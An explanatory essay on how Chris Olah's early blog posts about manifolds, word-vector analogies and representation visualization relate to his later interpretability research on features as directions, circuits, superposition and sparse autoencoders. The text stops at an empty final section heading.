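# How Chris Olah's later work revised the ideas of colah's blog

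## What did Chris Olah's blog say about how neural networks represent things?

Chris Olah is a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Fortune (2026), he leads research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Fortune also reports that he spent three years at the research group Google Brain from 2015, where he helped build tools for looking inside trained networks. In 2014 and early 2015 he published essays on his personal website, colah's blog, and four of them deal with what happens to data as it passes through a network. His later papers, written with many co-authors, kept some of the ideas in those essays and replaced others.

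A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per input. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output 0.9 and 0.2 for one photograph and 0.5 and 1.0 for another. Each pair of numbers is an activation vector and gives a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A thousand photographs give a thousand points, and the arrangement of these points is the layer's representation of the photographs. With 500 neurons, the points lie in a 500-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

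A direction is a line through that space, for example the one from the origin towards (0.6, 0.8). We find how far an activation vector extends along it by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70 for the first photograph and 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.10 for the second. If this direction stood for the amount of sky in a picture, the second photograph would have more sky, although neither neuron measures sky by itself. If the direction ran along the first neuron's axis instead, the result would equal that neuron's output.

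### Bending space without tearing it

Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (April 2014) starts with networks small enough that their representations can be plotted. An ordinary classifier ends by dividing its final representation with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The earlier layers therefore have to move the points until a flat boundary can put each class on its own side. Classes that can be divided this way are called linearly separable.

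In *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014), Olah examined what real data look like before any layer has processed them, using a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A point picked at random from that space looks like static, and digits occupy only a tiny part of it. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. Olah took this seriously because an image traces a continuous curve through pixel space if you gradually slide an object across it, enlarge the object, or change the lighting. If the hypothesis is right, the task of classification is to separate tangled manifolds. Olah did not treat it as settled, and the same post also described a rival picture, in which the data form blobs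 with tentacles. He added that "no one really knows".

In the April post, Olah then considers what a layer can do to such shapes, using the example of a layer that computes tanh(*Wx* + *b*). Here *x* is the list of input numbers, *W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that squeezes any number between −1 and 1. Multiplying by *W* rotates, stretches or shears the space, adding *b* slides it along, and tanh squeezes it one axis at a time. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs and *W* is invertible (its determinant is not zero), each of the three steps has a continuous inverse. The layer therefore can't fold the space, because no two points land on the same spot, or tear it, because nearby points stay nearby. Mathematicians call such a map a homeomorphism, and any stack of these layers is one too.

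This limits which datasets a narrow network can classify. Suppose class A is a disc of all the points within 1/3 of the origin in a plane, and class B is a ring of all the points between 2/3 and 1 from the origin. Olah claimed that no network with at most two neurons in each layer can classify these points, however deep it is. The proof has two cases.

If every weight matrix is invertible, the layers only bend the plane, and the ring still encloses the disc whatever shape it takes. Any straight line with the whole ring on one side also has the disc on that side, so no line separates the two. If some weight matrix is not invertible, that layer flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. Every straight path out of the disc runs into the ring, so the flattening puts some points of the disc exactly on top of points of the ring, and no later layer can separate them.

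When Olah trained a network with two hidden neurons on this dataset, it got stuck at about 80% accuracy. A third neuron makes the problem trivial because the layer can then bend the plane into a curved sheet in three-dimensional space. The disc bulges out to one side of the sheet, where a flat surface can separate it from the rest of the data.

The same thing happens in one dimension, where numbers make it easy to follow. In this example, A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and B is two intervals, one from −1 to −2/3 and the other from 2/3 to 1. A single neuron can stretch or flip the line but keeps the points in order, so A stays between the two halves of B. Two neurons can separate A from B if one switches on when *x* passes −1/2 and the other when *x* passes 1/2. If we treat them as pure on-off switches for simplicity, an input of −0.8 gives (0, 0), 0 gives (1, 0), and 0.8 gives (1, 1).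 Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0, 1 and 0, so a cut at 1/2 isolates A. With smooth neurons, the line becomes a curve in the plane, and a straight line can separate the middle of the curve from its ends.

Olah's theorem leaves out ReLU, a very common alternative to tanh that replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU sends many different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse and the argument about homeomorphisms fails, but the limit still holds. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of the region a network assigns to a class extends to infinity, and their proof covers ReLU. Roughly, once a ReLU neuron outputs zero, lowering its input further doesn't affect later layers, so the region can continue indefinitely. A region that contains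 the disc and extends to infinity has to cross the ring.

Width is the more serious limitation. Olah acknowledged that all of these tasks would be quite easy with wider layers, and he cited a result that any *n*-dimensional manifolds can be untangled in 2*n* + 2 dimensions. If images of dogs and cats lay on ten-dimensional manifolds, 22 dimensions would be enough to untangle them, and layers with hundreds of neurons are common. Training can still fail to find the solution, as it did when one of his small networks tried to separate two tightly wound spirals that were separable in principle.

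Olah thought it unlikely that, in real data, cat images would completely surround dog images. He found links more plausible, as when two doughnut shapes pass through each other's holes, though mostly in higher-dimensional versions. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that networks no wider than their input cannot separate linked manifolds if they use tanh, sigmoid or ReLU. It also shows how to undo the links with extra width, skip connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer) or attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words.

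A network can also get nearly everything right without untangling two manifolds, by stretching the tangled parts very thin. Olah expected this to show up as sharp jumps in the output, and he pointed to the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that slight changes to an image could make good classifiers mislabel it. He admitted that someone who only wants accurate classification might not care, but his intuition was that the trick would prove a dead end. Commenting as colah3 (2025) in *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, an online discussion of an essay based on the 2014 post, he wrote that after a decade of trying to understand what goes on inside neural networks, he had found the topological perspective useful in places but had not made much progress with it.

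### A doubt about flat cuts

At the end of the April post, Olah wrote that he suspected linear separability, which lets a flat cut divide the classes, was "a huge, and possibly unreasonable, amount to demand of a neural network". He preferred to classify a new example by its nearest neighbours, using the labels of the stored examples whose activation vectors lie closest to its own. Points on the same manifold would then only need to be closer to each other than to points on other manifolds.

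Olah tried this on MNIST. He trained some small image networks in the usual way, to about 1% test error, then replaced the final classifying layer with nearest neighbours. The error consistently fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Olah thought the nearest neighbours let the networks recover a little from their mistakes. This modest gain is weak evidence for his suspicion, because training had still pushed the networks towards separating the classes with flat boundaries.

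Olah ran a better test by training networks for nearest-neighbour classification from the start. He classified each training example from the other examples in its batch, giving closer ones more weight. Even with a sophisticated architecture, the error fell only to 4 or 5%, several times that of the ordinary method. Olah had put very little effort into tuning, so the result does not rule out the idea, but it gives no support to the view that separating classes with flat boundaries was limiting networks. He said he still liked the approach aesthetically.

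Olah doubted that one cut at the end of a network was a good way to separate whole classes. He soon reported much more favourable evidence on the blog about a different question, whether a property such as gender or size has its own direction inside the network.

### Words as points, analogies as differences

*Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* (July 2014) is mostly a review of other people's results. In it, Olah argued that neural networks work so well because training produces good representations. His main example was the word embedding, a learned vector that stands for a word. He rejected the popular explanation that networks work well because one with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any function. He agreed that such a network can do this, but wrote that a lookup table can also match any training data, which gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour on new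 inputs.

These vectors typically have 200 to 500 entries, which start out random. In Olah's illustration, "cat" begins (0.2, −0.4, 0.7, …) and "mat" begins (0.0, 0.6, −0.1, …). One way to train the vectors is to take five-word sequences from Wikipedia, such as "cat sat on the mat", and replace a word in half of them with a random one, giving, for example, "cat sat song the mat". A network receives the vectors for the five words and predicts whether the sequence is intact. Training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network, and words with similar meanings end up with vectors that are close together.

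Olah explained that placing similar words close together helps a network generalize to new sentences. Suppose the network has seen "the wall is blue" but not "the wall is red". If "red" lies near "blue", the network can apply what it learned from the first sentence to the second. Since several words can change at once, the number of sentences it can generalize to grows exponentially with sentence length.

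More remarkable, in his view, was what happened on subtracting one word's vector from another's:

*W*("woman") − *W*("man") ≃ *W*("queen") − *W*("king")

Here *W* gives the vector for a word. The difference between the vectors for "aunt" and "uncle" is roughly the same too, so adding one fixed vector seems to turn a male word into its female counterpart. Olah saw that gender might be an easy case, because English pronouns make it matter for grammar. For example, "she is the uncle" is probably ungrammatical. But the experiments he was reviewing, by Mikolov and colleagues, had found the same pattern for much more sophisticated relationships. Nobody had trained for these properties, which he wrote "more or less popped out of the optimization process".

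The post does not explain in general why differences should line up like this. In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Allen and Hospedales later derived the pattern from a probabilistic definition of paraphrase. They objected that earlier explanations relied on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Olah then described work by Socher and colleagues that placed English and Mandarin words in one shared space. Training pulled known translations together, as expected, but translations the researchers had not supplied also ended up close. This is partly because similar words sit near each other, so aligning two words also brings their synonyms together. Olah added that if enough points line up, the step from male to female words should become the same in both languages, so aligning a pair of male words would also align the corresponding female words. He wrote that it felt as though the two languages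 had a similar "shape". He offered this as an intuition and did not test it in the post.

In similar experiments, networks mapped photographs into the space of word vectors. A network that had never trained on cats placed pictures of cats in the general area of "dog", and fairly near "cat". The Stanford version had only eight known classes, while a Google group used 1,000. Olah also reported that researchers in linguistics and language processing had criticised the conclusions people drew from such results. He did not feel qualified to set out their concerns and invited the critics to do so in the comments, so the post contains only the arguments for his view.

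By January 2015, Olah was using directions as a tool. In *Visualizing Representations*, he subtracted "woman" from "man" to get a masculine direction, then looked for the words furthest along it in a set of vectors trained on Wikipedia. Words at the masculine end tended to concern the military, leadership and sport, while those at the feminine end concerned pregnancy, romance and nursing. He stressed that this reflected the culture behind the text, and that another body of text would give other words. In a footnote, he wrote that word embeddings seem to encode meaning in directions, and that the experiments with photographs suggest this may be "somewhat general" in good high-level representations. He called a related statement in the main text "a very bold claim". The footnote is the closest the four posts come to the later linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent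 features as directions that add together and scale with intensity.

### Comparing representations by distance

The two visualization posts are mainly about distances and treat directions only as a side topic. In the MNIST post, Olah wanted to draw 784-dimensional data on a flat screen, ideally keeping the distance between every two images the same as in the original space. One method adds up the squared errors in those distances and moves the points to reduce the total, as if springs of the right lengths connected them. No drawing preserves every distance perfectly. Distances between raw pixels are also only a rough guide to similarity. In his example, two similar digits were 4.53 apart and two very different ones only 12.0. Another method, t-SNE, prioritizes keeping each point near its neighbours, and it gave much clearer clusters. Within the cluster of ones, the digits ran in order from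 leaning forward to leaning slightly back, the kind of smooth variation one would expect from the manifold hypothesis.

In January he applied these methods to the representations inside networks. To his surprise, a plot of sentence representations from an English-to-French translation system showed that they depended mostly on the first word.

Olah then wanted to compare the representations of different networks. If the same network is trained twice, the outputs of individual neurons will differ, even if both versions represent the data in much the same way. Two neurons may have swapped positions, or the whole arrangement of points may have rotated or flipped. Olah considered these differences unimportant, so he described each representation by the distances between all pairs of data points, which such changes don't affect. He could then use t-SNE to plot many networks on one map, with networks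 close together if they represented the same inputs as similar. Geoffrey Hinton named the method meta-SNE.

The method is designed so that it doesn't matter which neuron is which. The two photographs from the start of this section lie at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 1.0), about 0.89 apart. Swapping the neurons moves the points to (0.2, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.5), which are still 0.89 apart. A rotation also preserves the distance, even though it mixes the neurons' outputs instead of just relabeling the neurons. Meta-SNE could therefore place two networks at the same spot on the map even if one had a neuron for sky and the other represented sky across fifty neurons.

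Yet the same post has pictures in which the neurons' axes plainly matter. When Olah plotted a layer of five sigmoid neurons, whose outputs tend to be close to 0 or 1, the data gathered at the corners of a five-dimensional cube. In a ReLU layer, where many outputs are exactly zero, the points collected at the origin and along the axes. He called these patterns geometric fingerprints of the two kinds of layer. He did not connect them with the question of what a single neuron means, but readers can infer a connection from the texts. Rotating the ReLU layer's points would preserve every distance between them, but the points that had collected along the neurons' axes would no longer lie there.

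## How did concepts as directions become the central idea?

Meta-SNE compares whole representations, so it can't show what a particular neuron or direction stands for. Olah took up that question in *Feature Visualization* (2017), written with Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. They generated pictures that strongly activated one part of a trained image classifier at a time, instead of plotting thousands of inputs at once.

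### Pictures that excite a neuron

The method starts from random noise. For every pixel, a computer works out whether a slight change would raise or lower the chosen neuron's output. It then changes each pixel slightly in the way that raises the output, and repeats both steps many times. The same method works for a direction, but the computer raises a weighted sum of several neurons' outputs instead.

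Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing in a real photograph. Researchers get recognisable pictures by penalising such noise, or by randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step. These random changes favour patterns that still excite the neuron when the image is slightly altered.

Collecting photographs that excite a neuron is easier than optimising a picture to do so, but photographs also contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects. Optimised pictures help to separate the two, although a single one can mislead. One neuron's picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the authors generated several pictures for that neuron and also optimised them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs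 that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Cases like this led Olah and his co-authors to doubt that neurons were the right units of meaning, and to consider every direction in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found that neurons were interpretable more often. From experience, Olah and his co-authors had the impression that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than neurons. They gave no figures for this and hand-picked the random directions they displayed.

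They also tried adding neurons together. Optimising an image for a "black and white" neuron plus a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They explicitly compared this with the arithmetic of word embeddings, which is also behind the word analogies on Olah's blog. But they did not yet have a theory of directions, and wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones existed.

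### Three claims and a car detector

By 2020 Olah was ready to propose one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features to form circuits.
- Similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

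A single neuron also counts as a direction, and the researchers mostly studied single neurons, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Their best evidence that features are understandable came from curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Images optimised to activate these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually switched off and the detector for the next angle switched on. They also built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence about one family of neurons, but it can't establish that features in general are understandable.

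A car detector in a later layer illustrates what they meant by a circuit. This neuron receives the outputs of earlier features over a patch of the image, and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. In a simplified version with invented numbers, windows add 1 in the top half and subtract 1 in the bottom half, wheels do the opposite, and the neuron has an offset of −1. An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Windows at the top without wheels give 1 − 1 = 0. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore responds only when both parts are present and in the right places.

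Olah and colleagues valued circuits because they make explanations testable. Anyone who understands the car detector's circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its weights. The car detector also gave them a reason to speak of directions as well as neurons, because the next layer has no neuron that detects only cars. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

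The authors had the least evidence for universality, their claim that features and circuits recur across networks, and they described that evidence as anecdotal. They had seen both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known image networks. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. A couple of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on a different collection of photographs.

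Universality resembles two ideas from the blog. In July 2014 Olah had written that English and Mandarin word embeddings seemed to have a similar "shape", and in *Visualizing Representations* he suggested using meta-SNE to ask whether two equally successful models do similar things internally. Olah and colleagues do not mention embeddings across languages when they argue for universality, so the connection is an inference. The bilingual case is also weaker evidence, because training had pulled known translations together, whereas the image networks were separate. The claim in *Zoom In* is also stronger than saying that networks have similar representations, because two networks could look alike overall while containing different features. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would give highly correlated outputs.

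### Word vectors as evidence

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard that Olah co-authored, returned to the word analogies. The blog had presented them as a remarkable property of word embeddings, but the paper listed them first among findings that supported a general view of neural networks, the linear representation hypothesis. The other findings included similar arithmetic in image generators and the many neurons that each seem to detect one understandable thing. Since a neuron's axis is a direction, the authors could treat a curve detector and a gender direction as two examples of the same phenomenon.

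In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation vector equals *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *W*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *x*₁ its strength. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activation vectors has to be linear.

Suppose a word embedding has two dimensions, with royalty along the first axis and femaleness along the second:

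| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (3, 0.1) |
| queen | (3, 1) |

Then king − man + woman = (3 − 1 + 1, 0.1 − 0 + 1) = (3, 1.1). This is 0.1 away from "queen" and 1.0 away from "king", so "queen" is the nearest word. The match is not exact because the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1), while the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 0.9).

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this kind of structure. First, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output rises as the inputs match a template more closely. Layers therefore naturally produce features that grow with intensity. Second, the next layer can use these features easily. A neuron there can read femaleness from the vectors above with the weights (0, 1), but it could not read a feature stored in a non-linear way in a single step. Third, separate directions may help a network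 apply what it has learned to new combinations of features, which resembles Olah's 2014 argument about blue and red walls.

These reasons explain why linear features would be convenient, but they do not prove that networks use them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a network with several layers can store and retrieve information non-linearly, though they suspected this would usually be inefficient. They also pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on how one defines the features. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a non-linear representation can often be redescribed as a linear one with stranger features.

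### When the axes matter

If features are directions, they could point anywhere, yet some of them line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues explained this with the idea of a privileged basis, a set of axes that features are more likely to line up with because of the network's architecture.

Word embeddings don't have one. We can see this by rotating the four words above, turning each (*x*, *y*) into (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*):

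| Word | Rotated vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0.6, 0.8) |
| woman | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| king | (1.72, 2.46) |
| queen | (1, 3) |

Now king − man + woman = (0.92, 3.06), which is still 0.1 away from "queen". Neither axis measures royalty or femaleness any more, but the analogy works as well as before. If we also adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same. Training therefore doesn't favor the first arrangement, and a researcher who wants the gender direction has to find it, for example by subtracting "man" from "woman".

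A ReLU breaks this symmetry. If the network applied one to the rotated vectors, "woman" would change from (−0.2, 1.4) to (0, 1.4), and no later rotation could recover the −0.2. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. A feature with a neuron to itself also has an advantage, because the ReLU can cut off its weak, noisy values without disturbing other features. This is why neurons in image networks and in some layers of language models have a privileged basis.

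This would explain why, in 2017, Olah and his co-authors found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. It also fits the plot from Olah's 2015 post that showed a ReLU layer's points gathering along the axes, although this connection is an inference. A privileged basis only makes features more likely to align with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues stressed that they often don't.

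### How well do the analogies hold up?

The king and queen example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013). Elhage and colleagues cited the result with a "but see" reference, and other researchers had already found reasons for caution. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that the vector arithmetic is equivalent to looking for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". "Queen" may therefore do well partly because it was already close to "king".

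Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, examined the top ten candidates for king − man + woman. "Queen" came first, but only two of the ten had the right gender and number. A gender direction may still exist, because word vectors typically have hundreds of dimensions, and a word with the wrong gender can be close if it matches in most other respects. But one correct answer is weak evidence that the arithmetic has isolated gender.

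Church also criticised the standard test, a set of 19,544 analogies. Its words repeat so often that only 905 of the 300,000 words in the vocabulary can be answers, and the third word of an analogy narrows the answer to one or two possibilities 99.6% of the time. Using these patterns, Church built a "cheating" solution that scored 98.7%. Word vectors can't use these shortcuts, so their scores are genuine, but they did much worse on questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, so success on the standard test is a poor guide to analogies in general.

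*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern to how often words occur near each other. In its model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance that the word occurs near another given word.

The neighbour "duchess" can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Feminine words might appear near it 3 times as often as chance would predict, masculine words 0.5 times, royal words 4 times and common words 0.5 times. Multiplying these factors gives 0.25 for "man", 1.5 for "woman", 2 for "king" and 12 for "queen". The differences within the two pairs are unequal, at 1.25 and 10, but in both pairs the feminine word scores six times as high. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals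 the step from "king" to "queen". The same holds for every other neighbour, and word vectors built from these logarithms have the same pattern.

Korchinski and colleagues found that, on text from Wikipedia, vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from raw values. Their model also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete the direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen". However, they measured accuracy on the same 19,544 analogies that Church had criticised. Their explanation also rests on the statistics of text, whereas Elhage and colleagues' reasons concern what layers can easily compute. Word analogies may therefore support the general hypothesis less strongly than they seem to, since they could arise even if those reasons were wrong.

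Evidence from inside a language model is more direct. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tried the same arithmetic on activation vectors from Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. The model produced these vectors as it read the names of countries and capitals after the words "She travelled to". With the raw vectors, the word nearest the result was correct at best about half the time.

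They then isolated the information about meaning in each vector, using the weights of the parts of the model that copy word meanings. Accuracy rose to about the level the model reached when prompted to complete the analogies. Isolating the information about spelling in a similar way raised accuracy on pairs such as "code" and "coding" from around 30% to around 80%. So the model does have consistent directions for these relationships, but other information about the same word obscures them. Feucht and colleagues also pointed to an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which a smaller model, GPT2-Medium, itself used such a direction to produce an answer. Some of its later layers produced a vector that, added to the one for "Poland", led the model to output "Warsaw".

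### From a doubt to a starting assumption

In 2014 Olah suspected that linear separability was too much to demand of a network. Eight years later, he and his co-authors called linear representations "the natural format for neural networks to represent information in". Their experiments assumed this, using small models designed so that every feature corresponds to a direction.

Olah's doubt concerned whole classes and the hypothesis concerns individual features, so the two do not directly contradict each other, but they are closely related. If a layer has a direction for "cat", with high values for cats and low values for everything else, a flat boundary across that direction separates the cats. The hypothesis requires such directions for a great many features at once, and also requires that the features vary in strength and add together. In that respect, it is stricter than the requirement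 Olah had thought unreasonable.

This comparison comes from the texts, but Olah made a broader one himself in his 2025 comment as colah3, where he wrote that he had had "a lot more success" with the linear representation hypothesis and with circuits than with topology.

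## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

A direction can point anywhere in activation space, so researchers have to search for the ones that matter. If every feature had its own neuron, they could instead go through each layer neuron by neuron. Curve detectors made this look possible, but *Zoom In* also reported two findings that count against it.

### Cats, cars and dogs

One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared some subtle property and decided they did not. The pictures they had optimised to excite the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate things. They called neurons like this polysemantic.

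Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

The other finding was that the layer after the car detector seemed to spread the car feature over several dog neurons. Because the network had separated cars from dogs before mixing them, Olah and colleagues suspected that the mixing was useful. They called it superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. A later layer can still work out whether a car or a dog is present, as long as the two don't appear together. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, which leaves plenty of room for such arrangements.

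*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "dog" along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as neurons, so this is not superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

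### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that neural networks use superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* they looked for it in networks small enough to draw. Such a network receives a list *x* of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer numbers and then tries to reproduce the original list:

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *x* by *W* adds these directions together in proportion to the features' strengths, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ then measures how far the sum extends along each direction. Adding *b* shifts each output by a fixed amount, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

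With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. If they were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. If five equally important features were each active only 5% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

We can check how well this works in a simplified version where every direction has length 1 and every offset is −0.309. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each extends 0.309 along the other. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, which gives −0.809. If we number the features around the pentagon and give every active one a strength of 1, the outputs are:

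| Output | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118 → 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | 1 | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature comes back at about 0.69, with no false signals. Two neighbouring features that are active together also come back. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, neither comes back, and feature 2 appears although it was absent. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. Trained networks make the directions slightly longer than 1, which brings a lone feature back closer to its true strength but doesn't fix these pairs.

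The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have more than one.

The ReLU also matters because without it, every overlap between directions causes an error. Elhage and colleagues explained that such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU removes negative overlaps on its own, and the offset pushes small positive ones below zero so that the ReLU removes them too. In a larger experiment, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features often came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which puts two features in each dimension.

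This clearly demonstrates that training can produce superposition, but "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The two middle numbers in the pentagon network also don't pass through a ReLU of their own, so they are more like a word embedding, which has no privileged basis, than a layer of neurons. However, the paper does show that small networks can compute the absolute values of features in superposition, so some calculation is possible in this state.

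### Redesigning the neurons

One response to polysemantic neurons is to build a network that has fewer of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper Olah also co-authored, tried this in language models a few months before the toy-model paper appeared. They changed the activation function, the step that ReLU performs in the networks above, to

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

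Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share leaves a strong signal in one neuron almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly (4, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron.

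This also made the models perform only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size restored their performance. But the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by allowing superposition again, since the step returns a faint pattern spread over many neurons to normal size before the next layer receives it.

To measure the benefit, some of the authors looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the rates were closer, at 42% and 33%.

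Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in this measure because it covered only strong responses. A neuron can have a clear meaning when it is highly active but also respond more weakly to many different things.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

The next year, the Anthropic group gave up on changing the architecture. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained that training can favor polysemantic neurons in language models even where superposition is impossible. Their example is a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has one of four equally common features, A to D, and each is followed by a different word. The network's penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct word.

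If the neuron detects only A, the network is right about A and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower penalty, even though one neuron can't hold features in superposition.

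Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite its activation vectors:

activation vector ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, *f* is its strength, and **b** is a fixed offset. The dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has neurons. Training penalises errors in the rewritten vector. It also penalises the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Suppose (1, 1) is a common activation vector. Building it from (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes a total strength of 2, while a single direction along (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. The single direction has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder learns it as a feature.

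The language model was tiny, with one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096. One of these features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of what activated the feature, and 98% of what activated it strongly. No neuron matched this feature, and the one whose activity tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

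One author then scored neurons and features without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoided the weakness of the SoLU ratings. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for features was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The scores come from a single rater and only 162 neurons and features, but the features also did better in automated tests with the language model Claude.

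An autoencoder could find patterns in the text that the language model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked this by switching features off. Without the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. They also replaced the layer's activation vectors with the autoencoder's versions, and the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer normally gives its predictions. So the features captured much of what the layer does but missed a substantial part.

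### The case for going back to neurons

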